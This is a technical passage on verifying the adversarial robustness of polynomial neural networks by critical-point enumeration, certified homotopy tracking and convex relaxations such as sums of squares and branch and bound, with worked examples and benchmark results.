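Elimination solves a system as one would by hand, by adding multiples of the equations to one another until an unknown drops out. Doing this systematically produces a Gröbner basis, an equivalent set of equations from which one can read off the number of solutions. Bates and colleagues give the example x² + y² = 1 and x² − y³ − y = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves y³ + y² + y = 0, which has three solutions. Each gives two values of x, so the system has six solutions.

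Algorithm 2 of Alexandr and colleagues uses this to compute the ED degree of a network. It chooses a random test point u and writes the critical system in its determinant form, without λ. It then uses saturation to remove the false solutions that this form introduces, which are the boundary points where ∇B is zero. The ED degree is the number of remaining solutions, counted with multiplicity.

The boundary x₁x₂ = 0 shows why saturation is necessary. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the determinant condition is (u₁ − x₁)x₁ = (u₂ − x₂)x₂. On the line x₁ = 0, this gives x₂ = u₂ or x₂ = 0, and on the line x₂ = 0, it gives x₁ = u₁ or x₁ = 0. The solutions (0, u₂) and (u₁, 0) are the feet of the perpendiculars from u to the two lines. The origin is also a solution and counts twice, so the total without saturation would be 4 instead of the correct ED degree of 2.

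All of this uses exact arithmetic, so there is no rounding and there are no paths to lose. The resulting count is specific to the given network, whereas the formulas for the ED degree assume generic weights, so it can tell a numerical solver how many solutions to find. Elimination can also compute the margin. For the example network and the test point (−3, 0), it produces the quartic equation in λ found earlier. Sturm's theorem counts the real roots of a polynomial in any interval, so it can be used to enclose each real root, and hence the margin, between two fractions. Stored weights are always rational numbers, so this works without approximating the network.

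The obstacle to elimination is the size of the equations. For the cubic network with eight inputs, the last equation would normally have degree 765 and enormous integer coefficients, and the intermediate equations can be even larger. Problems with symbolic parameters are harder still. Alexandr and colleagues used elimination to compute the ED discriminant of the example network, keeping the two coordinates of the test point as symbols, and got a polynomial of degree 6. For their attention modules, including the one with only four inputs, they call the same computation infeasible and use homotopy continuation instead.

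### Certified path tracking

Ordinary solvers check that Newton's method converges after each step, but it may have converged to a point on a different path. A certified tracker proves that it has stayed on the same path. *Certified numerical homotopy tracking* (2009) presented what it called the first practical implementation of such a tracker, when existing software relied on heuristics. It builds on Smale's alpha theory, which gives a condition that can be checked at a single point and guarantees that Newton's method will converge to a nearby solution.

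Many newer trackers use interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers and guarantees that the true result lies within the computed range. *Certifying Galois/monodromy Actions via Homotopy Graphs* (2026) describes how such a tracker alternates between predicting the next part of the path, which it encloses in a box, and refining the approximation so that the next step can be longer. A simple predictor assumes that the solution stays where it is, while better ones bend the box along the path. If the box is too narrow, the path is likely to leave it, and the proof fails. Algpath, a program for certified tracking, appeared in 2025. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (2025) studies trackers that use the Krawczyk method, an interval version of Newton's method.

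*Rigid homotopies for sampling from algebraic varieties* (2026) analyses the amount of computation needed for polynomials with Waring structure, which are sums of powers of linear functions. The boundary polynomial B of a network with one hidden layer has this form, apart from the constants.

One can also certify only the endpoints of the paths. *Implementing real polyhedral homotopy* (2022) calls an approximate solution certified if a method such as Newton's can refine it to any accuracy, towards an exact solution that is the only one nearby. Breiding and colleagues combine such checks with the known number of solutions. For the cubic network with eight inputs, there can be at most 765 isolated critical points. If a solver returns 765 disjoint boxes, and interval arithmetic proves that each contains a solution, then none is missing, however the solver found them. The boxes also give a range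 for each real critical point's distance from the test point. If one range lies entirely below all the others, it contains the margin.

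## What the word exact guarantees

Alexandr and colleagues call their Algorithm 1 exact, and their introduction promises "provably correct certificates" whenever one can solve the underlying algebraic problem. The word "exact" can describe the mathematics, the solver or the final number:

- The formulation is exact if the margin equals the smallest distance from the test point to a real solution of the critical system.
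- The solver is complete if it finds every isolated complex solution, apart from failures caused by rounding.
- The output is rigorous if the computer has proved that the margin exceeds ε, rounding errors included.

The published implementation is complete in this sense, but its output is not rigorous. It accepts an endpoint as real if the imaginary parts are below a tolerance, and it proves nothing about the endpoints. The formulation is exact only if the nearest boundary point is smooth, and Algorithm 1 does not check this condition.

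### A cusp that the critical system misses

The curve x₂² = x₁³ lies in the half-plane x₁ ≥ 0 and has a cusp at the origin. From the test point (−1, 0), the squared distance to a point on the curve is (x₁ + 1)² + x₁³. This increases with x₁, so the nearest point is the cusp, and the margin is 1.

With B = x₂² − x₁³, the critical system is

x₁ + 1 − 3λx₁² = 0,

x₂ + 2λx₂ = 0,

x₂² − x₁³ = 0.

The second equation requires x₂ = 0 or λ = −½. If x₂ = 0, the third equation gives x₁ = 0, and the first becomes 1 = 0, which is impossible. If λ = −½, the first equation becomes 3x₁² + 2x₁ + 2 = 0, whose discriminant is −20. The system therefore has four complex solutions and no real ones. Algorithm 1 starts with an infinite margin and finds no real endpoint to replace it, so it certifies every radius. This is wrong, because the input (1, 0), two units away, belongs to the other class.

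A cubic network with two inputs and three hidden units has exactly this boundary:

B = [(1 + x₂)³ + (1 − x₂)³]/6 − x₁³ − 1/3.

The two cubes in the bracket add up to 2 + 6x₂², so B = x₂² − x₁³. Multiplying both scores by 6 leaves the boundary unchanged and allows integer weights, which a computer stores without rounding.

Other test points have the same problem. The Voronoi cell of a boundary point is the set of all test points that have it as a nearest point. For a smooth point of a plane curve, the cell is part of a line. Brandt and Weinstein (2019), in *Voronoi Cells in Metric Algebraic Geometry of Plane Curves*, describe the cell of this cusp by an inequality that they take from *Voronoi Cells of Varieties* (2018):

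27x₂⁴ + 128x₁³ + 72x₁x₂² + 32x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁ ≤ 0.

To check it, write the points of the curve as (t², t³) and let the test point be (u₁, u₂). The squared distance to (t², t³) exceeds the squared distance to the cusp by

t²(t⁴ + t² − 2u₂t − 2u₁).

The cusp is nearest exactly when the quartic in brackets is never negative. This quartic is convex, so it has at most two real roots, and its discriminant shows whether it has any. The discriminant is −16 times the left-hand side of the inequality, with (u₁, u₂) in place of (x₁, x₂).

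The cell has positive area, and close to the cusp, where the term 2x₁ dominates, it covers almost the entire left half-plane. In some parts of the cell, the error is harder to notice than an infinite margin. At the test point (−0.4, 1), for example, the critical system has two real solutions, and Algorithm 1 would report the distance to the nearer one, 1.090. The true margin is 1.077, the distance to the cusp.

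Some singular points cause no trouble. Brandt and Weinstein show that the Voronoi cell of a node, where two branches cross in different directions, contains only the node. If two branches touch, the cell is one-dimensional, so a random test point misses it. An isolated point of the curve has a two-dimensional cell, but the network predicts the same class all around that point, so the verifier misses only a tie, not an input of another class.

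### Smooth boundaries and how to check for them

Generic networks have smooth boundaries, so the cusp example is an exception. The difference β between the two output biases only shifts B, so B = P + β, where P does not depend on β. At a singular point of the boundary, ∇P = 0 and P = −β. A polynomial takes only finitely many values at the points where its gradient vanishes, so for a network of any depth, all but finitely many choices of β give a smooth boundary. In the cusp network, β = −1/3 is the only value that gives a singular boundary.

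If a shallow network has no more hidden units than inputs, its weight vectors are linearly independent, and every unit contributes to B, then the gradient of B is zero only where the input to every hidden unit is zero. B equals β at those points, so the boundary is smooth whenever the two output biases differ. A cusp network with two inputs therefore needs at least three hidden units.

A boundary can also be smooth but nearly singular. If we raise β by 10⁻⁶ in the cusp network, the nearest boundary point to (−1, 0) becomes (0.01, 0), which is smooth. The critical system now has a real solution there, but its multiplier is about 3,367. If we raise β by 10⁻¹⁵ instead, the multiplier exceeds three billion, and a solver could easily misclassify the path as one that goes to infinity.

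The Fritz John conditions repair the formulation. They put a multiplier μ₀ on the distance term as well:

μ₀(x − ξ) + λ∇B(x) = 0 and B(x) = 0, with μ₀ and λ not both zero.

If μ₀ is not zero, dividing by it gives the KKT conditions. If μ₀ = 0, then ∇B = 0, so the point is singular. Every nearest point falls under one of these two cases, with no smoothness assumption, but singular points are degenerate solutions, which are harder to compute. The cusp, for example, has multiplicity three as a solution.

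Another repair is to look for singular points separately. The equations ∇B = 0 do not involve the test point, so they need to be solved only once for each pair of classes. For a cubic network with eight inputs, they have at most 2⁸ = 256 isolated solutions. If a solver finds 256 distinct solutions and B is nonzero at all of them, the boundary is smooth. Otherwise, the verifier can add to its candidates every real solution where B is zero or too close to zero to tell. An extra candidate can only lower the reported margin, so this cannot cause a false certificate.

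### Infinitely many critical points

If the decision boundary is the unit sphere and the test point is its centre, the stationarity equation is (1 + 2λ)x = 0. Every point of the sphere solves it with λ = −½. The theorems behind homotopy continuation guarantee only that it finds isolated solutions, and this system has none.

All points of the sphere are at distance 1 from the centre, so a single real endpoint would give the right margin, but there may not be one. For example, suppose that a parameter homotopy for the circle in the plane moves the test point in a straight line from u₀ = (1, i/2) to the centre. The two critical points for a test point u are ±u/√(u·u). They do not change as u shrinks, so they stay at about ±(1.155, 0.577i) all the way. The verifier discards both because they are not real, and again reports an infinite margin.

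Moving the test point slightly avoids this. By the triangle inequality, moving it by a distance η changes the margin by at most η, so one can compute the margin at a random point within 0.001 of ξ and subtract 0.001 to get a lower bound on the margin at ξ. The same method works for test points on the ED discriminant, but not for the cusp, because the cusp is the nearest point for a whole region of test points.

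For the sphere, the method for quadratic networks also gives a proof that doesn't use critical points. With λ = −½, the expression ‖x‖² + 2λB(x) equals 1 for every x. Wherever the other class wins or ties, B is at least zero, so ‖x‖² is at least 1.

### Lost solutions and the real-or-complex decision

Even with a smooth boundary and a generic test point, rounding can make a path jump to a neighbouring one. The list then contains one solution twice and lacks another. In the literature on mechanical linkages, a computation had reported 92,736 solutions for a system with 22 unknowns. Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, found 92,752 and proved that these were distinct. The earlier list lacked only about one solution in 5,800, but in a robustness problem a single missing solution can be the nearest point.

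The tolerance for imaginary parts is another source of error. Consider the parabola x₁² + x₂ = 0, which a quadratic network with three hidden units can produce, and the test point (0, −½). The nearest point is the origin, at distance ½, and the critical system reduces to x₁³ = 0. Suppose rounding replaces the zero on the right by 10⁻¹⁶i. The triple root splits into three roots whose imaginary parts are about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ or 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ rejects all three as non-real. An endgame can estimate their common limit more accurately, but no fixed tolerance is right for every input.

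If a verifier mistakenly rejects a real solution of the KKT system, it can issue a false certificate, as with any other missing candidate. Accepting a non-real solution can only lower the reported margin, so at worst the verifier fails to certify a robust input. A verifier should therefore discard a solution only after proving that it is not real.

### Proving that a solution exists

Breiding and colleagues provide such proofs with interval arithmetic and the Krawczyk method, which dates from 1969. For one equation F(t) = 0, take an interval I with midpoint m and a number Y close to 1/F′(m). The Krawczyk operator is

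K(I) = m − Y·F(m) + (1 − Y·F′(I))(I − m),

where F′(I) is an interval that contains all the slopes of F on I. The first two terms are approximately a Newton step from m. The last term bounds how far the result can differ for other starting points in I. If K(I) lies inside I, the map t ↦ t − Y·F(t) sends I into itself, so it has a fixed point, and F is zero there. If 1 − Y·F′(I) is also small enough, the map brings any two points closer together, so there is only one such solution.

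For the test point (−3, 0) in the example network, the quartic is F(t) = t⁴ + 6t³ − 14t − 5. Let I be the interval from −0.39 to −0.37. At the midpoint, F is about 0.0116, and the slopes on I lie between −11.78 and −11.46. With Y = −0.086, the Newton step gives −0.3790, and the last term of K(I) is at most 0.00015 in size. So K(I) lies between −0.3792 and −0.3788, which is inside I. This proves that F has exactly one root in I. That root gives the nearest boundary point.

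For a system of equations, I is a box in complex space and Y is a matrix. The solution in I is real if the complex conjugate of K(I) also lies inside I. The critical system has real coefficients, so the conjugate of a solution is also a solution. Both lie in I, which contains only one solution, so they are equal. If the range for the imaginary part of some coordinate excludes zero, the solution is not real. When neither test succeeds, a conservative verifier keeps the solution as a candidate.

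The older program alphaCertified, by Hauenstein and Sottile, relies on Smale's alpha theory. Its test multiplies the length of the next Newton step by a number that measures how strongly the function curves. If the product is below about 0.157, Newton's method converges quadratically to a true solution. For the quartic at t = −0.38, the product is about 0.0006. For rigorous results, the program uses exact rational arithmetic, which is slow. In one example, Breiding and colleagues certified 3,264 solutions, each a conic tangent to five given conics, in less than three seconds, while alphaCertified took more than 36 hours.

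Their certify function has been part of HomotopyContinuation.jl, the package Alexandr and colleagues use, since version 2.1. Certifying the 92,752 solutions above took 38 seconds. At that rate, certifying 765 solutions would take about a third of a second, far less time than finding them.

### Proving that none is missing

Both tests examine solutions that a solver has already found, so they give only a lower bound on the number of solutions. Only an upper bound from theory can show that the list is complete. The problem of the tangent conics has at most 3,264 complex solutions, so the 3,264 certified solutions are all of them. There is no such bound for the linkages, and Breiding and colleagues claim only that the system has at least 92,752 solutions.

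For a cubic network with eight inputs, 765 certified solutions are a complete list, whatever the weights. Finding all 765 also rules out isolated singular points. Suppose the boundary had one in addition to the 765 critical points. A small change to the coefficients of B would make the boundary smooth and generic, and the 765 critical points would move only a little. The singular point is an isolated solution of the Fritz John conditions for a generic test point, so it could not vanish under this change and would turn into at least one more critical point. There would then be at least 766 critical points, which is impossible because there can be at most 765.

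A check for missing solutions must compare the number found with the upper bound for the architecture, not with the count for the particular network, because Algorithm 2, the symbolic method, removes singular points before it counts. For the cusp network, the solver finds four solutions, which matches the count from Algorithm 2. The upper bound for a cubic curve is 9, so the list may still be incomplete.

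A list of critical points that falls short of the bound does not always mean a path has failed. The weights may be special, as in the cusp network, or two critical points may have merged. Unless a rigorous verifier can settle such cases another way, it has to return "unknown", which keeps it sound but makes it incomplete. When B has odd degree, an infinite margin must be wrong. Along almost every line, B is then an odd-degree polynomial in one variable, so it has a real root and the boundary is never empty.

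Proved formulas exist for deep networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input, and for those in which every layer after a wide first one has a single unit. For widths in between, there is no general formula to compare with, and the known values come from a numerical solver that could itself have missed solutions. The trace test is an independent check. It moves a line parallel to itself across a curve and adds up the coordinates of the intersection points. The sum changes linearly with the line's position if the list of points is complete, but generally does not if some points of an irreducible curve are missing.

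The parabola x₂ = x₁² and the lines x₂ = x₁ + s illustrate the test. For s = 0, 2 and 6, the intersection points have first coordinates 0 and 1, −1 and 2, and −2 and 3. Their sum is always 1, so it is linear in s. The larger coordinate alone is 1, 2 and 3, which is not linear in s. To apply the test to critical points, one moves the test point along a line, so that its critical points trace out a curve. A general slice of this curve usually contains more points than the ED degree, so the test requires tracking extra paths. In floating-point arithmetic, the test gives strong evidence but not a proof.

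Certified trackers, such as the one in *Certified homotopy tracking using the Krawczyk method* (2024), prevent jumps instead of detecting them afterwards. If the set of starting solutions is complete, the count is no longer needed to rule out jumps. Paths that end at singular solutions or at infinity still need separate treatment.

Even a rigorous margin applies only to the polynomial with the stored weights, evaluated without rounding. A deployed network rounds its scores, so it can misclassify inputs very close to the boundary. In the example network, the relaxation guarantees a lead of at least 0.025 everywhere within 0.10 of the test point (0, 1), which is far more than rounding could change.

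### The soundness benchmark

Alexandr and colleagues tested their verifier on networks with planted adversarial examples, following the design of SoundnessBench, an existing test for verifiers. All the networks have eight input variables and two classes. They varied the width of the hidden layer (6 or 10), the activation degree (2 or 3) and the radius ε (0.2 or 0.5), which gives eight configurations. Each configuration has ten inputs with a planted adversarial example and ten without, for a total of 160 cases.

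The inputs are random points of the cube [−1, 1]⁸ with random labels. Each planted adversarial example lies in a random direction from its input, at a distance between 0.98ε and ε. The network was then trained for 5,000 epochs to give the input its label and the planted point the opposite label. Ordinary attacks have difficulty finding points in such a thin shell. If training succeeds on both points, the input is not robust at radius ε, and a sound verifier must not certify it. Inputs without a planted example are included to expose a verifier that never certifies anything, though some of them may also be non-robust.

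The verifier rejected all 80 planted cases. The table gives its results on the clean cases and the average running time, with the generic ED degree for comparison.

| Hidden units | d | ε | Clean cases rejected | Seconds per case | Generic ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.045 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.055 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 30% | 0.033 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.034 | 16 |
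| 6 | 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 5.80 | 189 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 40% | 5.44 | 189 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.2 | 30% | 4.61 | 765 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 50% | 4.46 | 765 |

The running time does not follow the ED degree. If the solver followed 765 paths for cubic networks of either width, 576 of them led to no critical point at width 6. Diverging paths often need many small steps, which could explain why the narrower networks took longer. The difference between squares and cubes is much larger. At width 10, going from squares to cubes multiplies the ED degree by 48 and the running time by more than 130.

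Rejecting all 80 cases is good evidence against frequent errors. If the cases were independent, a verifier that wrongly certified 3.7% of such inputs would still reject all 80 about one time in twenty. But the ten planted cases in each configuration share one network, so they are not fully independent. Random initialisation and training make an exactly singular boundary very unlikely, so the benchmark does not test for the cusp problem.

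The benchmark also does little to test the accuracy of the margin. A planted case counts as a success if the verifier finds any boundary point within ε, so the solver can miss the nearest point and still pass. The benchmark does not check the 46 clean inputs that the verifier certified. Half of the configurations use quadratic networks, for which searching for a single multiplier gives the margin independently. Comparing that margin with the verifier's would have tested the accuracy directly.

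The experiment used networks with eight inputs and at most ten hidden units, so it does not show how the method scales. No other verifier was run on the same networks, so the running times do not show whether computing all the critical points is faster or slower than the alternatives.

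## Relaxations and branch and bound for polynomial networks

A verifier can certify a radius ε without finding the nearest boundary point. If the first class leads at the test point ξ, it is enough to prove that B stays positive within distance ε of ξ. Any positive lower bound on B over that region proves this, even if it is far below the true minimum. A lower bound on the distance from ξ to the boundary also works if it exceeds ε. Relaxations produce such bounds. When the bound is too loose, the verifier leaves the input undecided.

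### Interval bounds

The simplest relaxation starts from a range for each input and computes a range for every later quantity in the network. It suits the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by the largest change in any single input, because the points within ℓ∞ distance r of ξ form a box. A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at the bottom of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the top. The range of a product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints.

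In the example network at ξ = (0, 1), the first hidden unit squares x₁ + 2x₂, which lies between 2 − 3r and 2 + 3r. The second squares 3x₁ + x₂ + 1, which lies between 2 − 4r and 2 + 4r. The lowest possible f₁ minus the highest possible f₂ is then 1 − 84r − 7r², which is positive for r up to 0.0119. Subtracting the scores before inserting the ranges gives 1 − 28r − 7r², which is positive for r up to 0.0354. The true minimum of B over the box is 1 − 12r − 3r², so the margin in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.0817.

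Both bounds are loose because they let the two hidden units take their worst values together, which no single input can produce. The first unit is smallest when both inputs are low, and the second is largest when both are high. Each further layer can loosen the bounds more in the same way.

### A convex lower bound

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a tighter relaxation, α-convexification, in their verifier VPN. If each input x_i lies between l_i and u_i, they replace B by

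B_α(x) = B(x) + α Σ (x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i).

Inside the box, each added product is zero or negative, so B_α never exceeds B. The products also add 2α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If λ is the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian of B anywhere in the box and α is at least −λ/2, then B_α is convex on the box, and local search converges to its global minimum there.

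In the example network, the lowest eigenvalue is −16.18, so α = 8.09 is enough. The minimum of B_α is at the corner (r, 1 − r) of the box, where the added products are zero. The bound is therefore exact and certifies every radius below 0.0817.

A network with three inputs shows what happens when the bound is not exact. Let the test point be the origin, the ℓ∞ radius 1 and

B = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + 1.2.

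Four squaring units can produce this, because twice the sum of the products equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − x₁² − x₂² − x₃². B is linear in each input separately, so its minimum over the cube is at a corner. At every corner, at least two inputs are equal, so the three products add up to 3 or −1. The lowest value of B is therefore 0.2, so the prediction is robust. But the interval bound is 1.2 − 3 = −1.8. The lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −1, so the smallest allowed α is ½, which gives B_α = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² − 0.3. The minimum of B_α is −0.3, so the input remains undecided.

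VPN uses a larger α than necessary. It computes an interval for every second derivative and combines the intervals into one matrix, whose lowest eigenvalue is at most that of any Hessian in the box. It then sets α to half the largest absolute eigenvalue of this matrix. In the three-input example, this gives α = 1 and a bound of −1.8, no better than interval arithmetic. The advantage is that the power method finds this eigenvalue using only products of the matrix with vectors. VPN computes these products without storing the matrix, which would have about 764 million entries for a 96 × 96 colour image with 27,648 inputs.

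VPN minimises B_α by projected gradient descent, which takes downhill steps and moves the point back to the box whenever it leaves. After finitely many steps, the value is still slightly above the minimum, so it is not strictly a lower bound. The minimum over the box of the tangent plane to B_α at the final point would be one, since a convex function never falls below its tangent planes, and it is easy to compute.

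### Semidefinite relaxation and the choice of norm

If B is quadratic, one can give each input its own α and find the values that give the best bound by solving a semidefinite program. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, study an equivalent form of this program. They replace each perturbation z_i with a vector v_i of length at most the radius, and each product z_i z_j with the dot product v_i·v_j. Any real perturbation corresponds to a set of parallel vectors, so the relaxation covers every possible attack, but it also allows vectors that point in different directions. In the three-input example, three unit vectors at 120° to one another have dot products of −½, which add up to −1.5, so the bound is again −0.3.

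A Euclidean ball has only one constraint, ‖x − ξ‖² ≤ ε², so there is only one multiplier α. By the S-lemma, the best α gives an exact bound. A box in n dimensions has n constraints, and the S-lemma no longer guarantees exactness. A quadratic network is therefore easy to verify exactly in the Euclidean norm, but not in the ℓ∞ norm.

Awasthi and colleagues' results concern polynomial threshold functions, which are two-class classifiers that predict the sign of a polynomial. All their distances are in the ℓ∞ norm:

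- For degree 1, the worst perturbation of size δ moves every input by δ in the direction that reduces the lead, so an exact answer takes linear time.
- For degree 2, a polynomial-time randomised algorithm either certifies the radius δ or finds an adversarial example within Cδ√(log n), where C is a constant.

The degree-2 algorithm solves the semidefinite program and certifies the input if the predicted class keeps a positive lead. Otherwise, it uses a random Gaussian vector to turn the vectors back into numbers. On average, the resulting perturbation reduces the lead as much as the relaxation allows, but individual coordinates can exceed δ. The factor of √(log n) arises because the largest of n Gaussian variables is typically of that order. For 784 inputs, it is about 2.6 before multiplying by C.

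The same methods give learning algorithms. If some degree-1 classifier is robust at radius δ on the whole data distribution, Awasthi and colleagues can learn one that is robust at δ on nearly all of it. For degree 2, the learned classifier is robust only at a radius smaller than δ by a factor of order √(log n).

### Sums of squares

A relaxation that handles polynomials of any degree, and that one can tighten step by step, is the hierarchy introduced by Jean-Bernard Lasserre in 2001. To prove that a polynomial f is at least γ wherever the constraints g_j ≥ 0 and h_i = 0 hold, one looks for an identity

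f − γ = σ₀ + Σ σ_j g_j + Σ φ_i h_i,

in which σ₀ and every σ_j are sums of squares and the φ_i are arbitrary polynomials. On the feasible set, the right-hand side cannot be negative. The order N of the relaxation limits every term to degree 2N. Finding the largest γ is again a semidefinite program, and a higher order never gives a worse bound. A stronger version also allows products of the constraints.

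In the three-input example, let S be the sum of the three products. Order 2 of the stronger version settles the question with the identity

4(1 + S) = (1 + S)² + (1 − x₁²)(x₂ + x₃)² + (1 − x₂²)(x₁ + x₃)² + (1 − x₃²)(x₁ + x₂)² + (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) + (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₃²) + (1 − x₂²)(1 − x₃²).

Every term on the right is nonnegative in the cube, so S is at least −1 and B is at least 0.2, which is the exact minimum. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. A semidefinite solver works in floating point and finds such identities only approximately, so a rigorous certificate needs an extra step to account for the error.

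The largest matrix at order N has one row for each monomial of degree at most N in n variables, for a total of C(n + N, N) rows. The order must be at least half the degree of B, so cubic networks start at order 2. The table compares these sizes with the ED degree of a cubic network whose single hidden layer is at least as wide as the input.

| Inputs n | Rows, N = 1 | Rows, N = 2 | Rows, N = 3 | ED degree, d = 3 |
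|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 45 | 165 | 765 |
| 20 | 21 | 231 | 1,771 | 3,145,725 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | about 81 million | about 3 × 10^236 |

At a fixed order, the size of the relaxation grows polynomially with the number of inputs, whereas the ED degree grows exponentially. With 20 inputs, a semidefinite solver can easily handle order 2, while a list of all the critical points would contain more than three million. With 784 inputs, storing the order-2 matrix alone takes about 760 gigabytes. *GloptiNets* (2023) points out that, for a fixed number of inputs, the size grows like the order raised to the number of inputs.

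A network of high total degree does not necessarily need a high-order relaxation, because the output of each hidden unit can be treated as an extra variable. A ten-layer network of squares has total degree 1,024, but in these variables all its constraints are quadratic, so the relaxation can start at order 1. If the layers are narrow or sparsely connected, each constraint involves only a few variables, and several small matrices can replace the large one. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) uses a sparse relaxation of this kind at the lowest order. Mai, Magron and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable hierarchies of convex relaxations for polynomial optimization on the nonnegative orthant*, instead let the user choose the largest matrix size. In tests that included certifying multi-layer networks, they report better bounds than the standard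 hierarchy and running times several hundred times shorter.

If the constraints imply a bound on ‖x‖² in a suitable algebraic form, as a ball constraint does, the bounds converge to the true minimum as the order grows, but they may not reach it at any finite order. Nie (2010), in *An Exact Jacobian SDP Relaxation for Polynomial Optimization*, cites a theorem by Scheiderer that on any feasible set of dimension three or more, there is a polynomial whose minimum the hierarchy doesn't attain at any order, even with products of the constraints.

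### Adding the KKT equations

The margin problem is to minimise ‖x − ξ‖² subject to B = 0. If the nearest point is smooth, it also satisfies the critical system, so we can add the equations x − ξ + λ∇B = 0 as constraints, with λ as an extra variable. Nie, Demmel and Powers prove in *Minimizing Polynomials Over Semialgebraic Sets* that if the minimiser satisfies the KKT conditions, the bounds from the resulting relaxations converge to the true minimum, even when the feasible set is unbounded. If the equations also generate a radical ideal, the relaxation is exact at some finite order. An ideal is radical if it contains every polynomial that vanishes on all of its complex solutions. For critical systems with finitely many solutions, this means no solution is a multiple root, which is true for a generic test point.

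To prove this case, let m be the squared margin. At every real critical point, ‖x − ξ‖² − m is nonnegative, so it has a real square root. At a pair of complex conjugate critical points, we can choose conjugate square roots. Interpolation then gives a polynomial q with real coefficients that equals the chosen square root at each critical point. The polynomial ‖x − ξ‖² − m − q² vanishes at all these points, so it is a combination of the equations, which gives an identity of the required form with a single square.

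The number of critical points therefore still matters. For the cubic network with eight inputs, q must take prescribed values at 765 points. A polynomial of degree 4 in eight inputs has only 495 coefficients, so interpolation generally requires degree 5 or more, and q² then has degree at least 10. Sums of several squares may work at a lower degree, but the theorem puts no limit on the order. Enumeration, by contrast, has a known number of solutions to find. The advantage of the hierarchy is that it can be stopped early, since at any order it gives a valid lower bound on the margin as long as the nearest point satisfies the KKT conditions.

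If the nearest point is singular, the computed lower bound can exceed the true minimum, which is dangerous. Nie and colleagues give the example of minimising x subject to x³ ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, but the KKT conditions have no solution there, and the relaxation returns infinity. The cusp network fails in the same way. For the test point (−1, 0), the critical system has four solutions, all complex, and (3x₁ + 1)² = −5 at each of them. Modulo the critical equations, −1 is therefore a square. Since any polynomial p equals ((p + 1)/2)² − ((p − 1)/2)², every polynomial becomes a sum of squares, including ‖x − ξ‖² − γ for every γ. The relaxation would certify every radius, just as Algorithm 1 does.

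Nie avoids the multiplier by using the determinant form of the critical system, and he combines its conditions into 2n − 3 equations. For eight inputs, this gives 13 equations instead of 28. He proves that some finite order is exact if the boundary is smooth, including at its complex points, and a nearest point exists. The proof does not require a radical ideal. *Minimizing Rational Functions by Exact Jacobian SDP Relaxation Applicable to Finite Singularities* (Guo, Wang and Zhou, 2012) extends the result to sets with finitely many singular points, which include the cusp curve. For that curve, the single determinant condition is x₂(3x₁² + 2x₁ + 2) = 0. The cusp is the only real point on the curve that satisfies it, so the minimum is the correct margin of 1.

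Neither theorem gives a sufficient order in advance, but one can often recognise an exact bound afterwards. The unknowns of the dual semidefinite program form a moment matrix, whose entries stand in for averages of monomials over a set of points. If the rank of this matrix stops growing from one order to the next, the bound is exact and the minimisers can be computed from the matrix. *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation* (2011) develops a test of this kind that also covers Nie's relaxation.

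### Branch and bound in VPN

Branch and bound makes a loose relaxation complete by applying it to smaller and smaller boxes. In the three-input example, halving each input's range at zero splits the cube into eight smaller cubes. With α = ½, the convex bound is 1.075 on the two cubes where all the inputs have the same sign and 0.075 on the other six. All eight bounds are positive, so the prediction is certified, although the same bound on the whole cube was −0.3.

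VPN always cuts a box at the midpoint of its widest range. It stops if local search on B finds an adversarial example in any box. Otherwise, it discards boxes with a positive lower bound and cuts the rest.

The largest possible gap between B and B_α is α/4 times the sum of the squared side lengths. Halving one side of a cube removes three quarters of that side's contribution, which is less than 0.1% of the total when there are 784 inputs. Halving every side once would produce 2^784 boxes. For images, the first bound therefore has to be nearly good enough before any branching.

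In 2022, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested VPN on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 inputs), CIFAR-10 (small colour images, 3,072 inputs) and STL10 (larger colour images, 27,648 inputs). They first compared it with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, on quadratic networks with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10 at radius 1/255, a change of one brightness level in every colour value, both methods verified 277 of the 460 correctly classified images and found adversarial examples for the other 183. The reported times, apparently averages per image, were 1.0 seconds for VPN and 250 seconds for Gurobi. On STL10, Gurobi ran out of memory. On CIFAR-10 at radius 4/255, VPN reached its limit of 60 seconds per rival class on five images, while Gurobi decided all of them.

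A second experiment used convolutional networks of degrees 2 and 4 and replaced the convex bound with either interval arithmetic or DeepT-Fast, which tracks how intermediate values depend on shared inputs. The table gives the percentage of images that each version both classified correctly and verified. The "upper limit" is the percentage that could still be robust, given the adversarial examples found.

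| Dataset, degree | Radius | Accuracy | Intervals | DeepT-Fast | VPN | Upper limit | VPN time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 0.015 | 98.6 | 0 | 91.3 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 50 |
| MNIST, 4 | 0.026 | 98.6 | 0 | 59.7 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 1/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 23.3 | 44.4 | 44.6 | 136 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 63.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 25.4 | 27.5 | 89 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 62.6 | 0 | 19.5 | 45.5 | 46.7 | 275 |
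| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 62.6 | 0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 224 |
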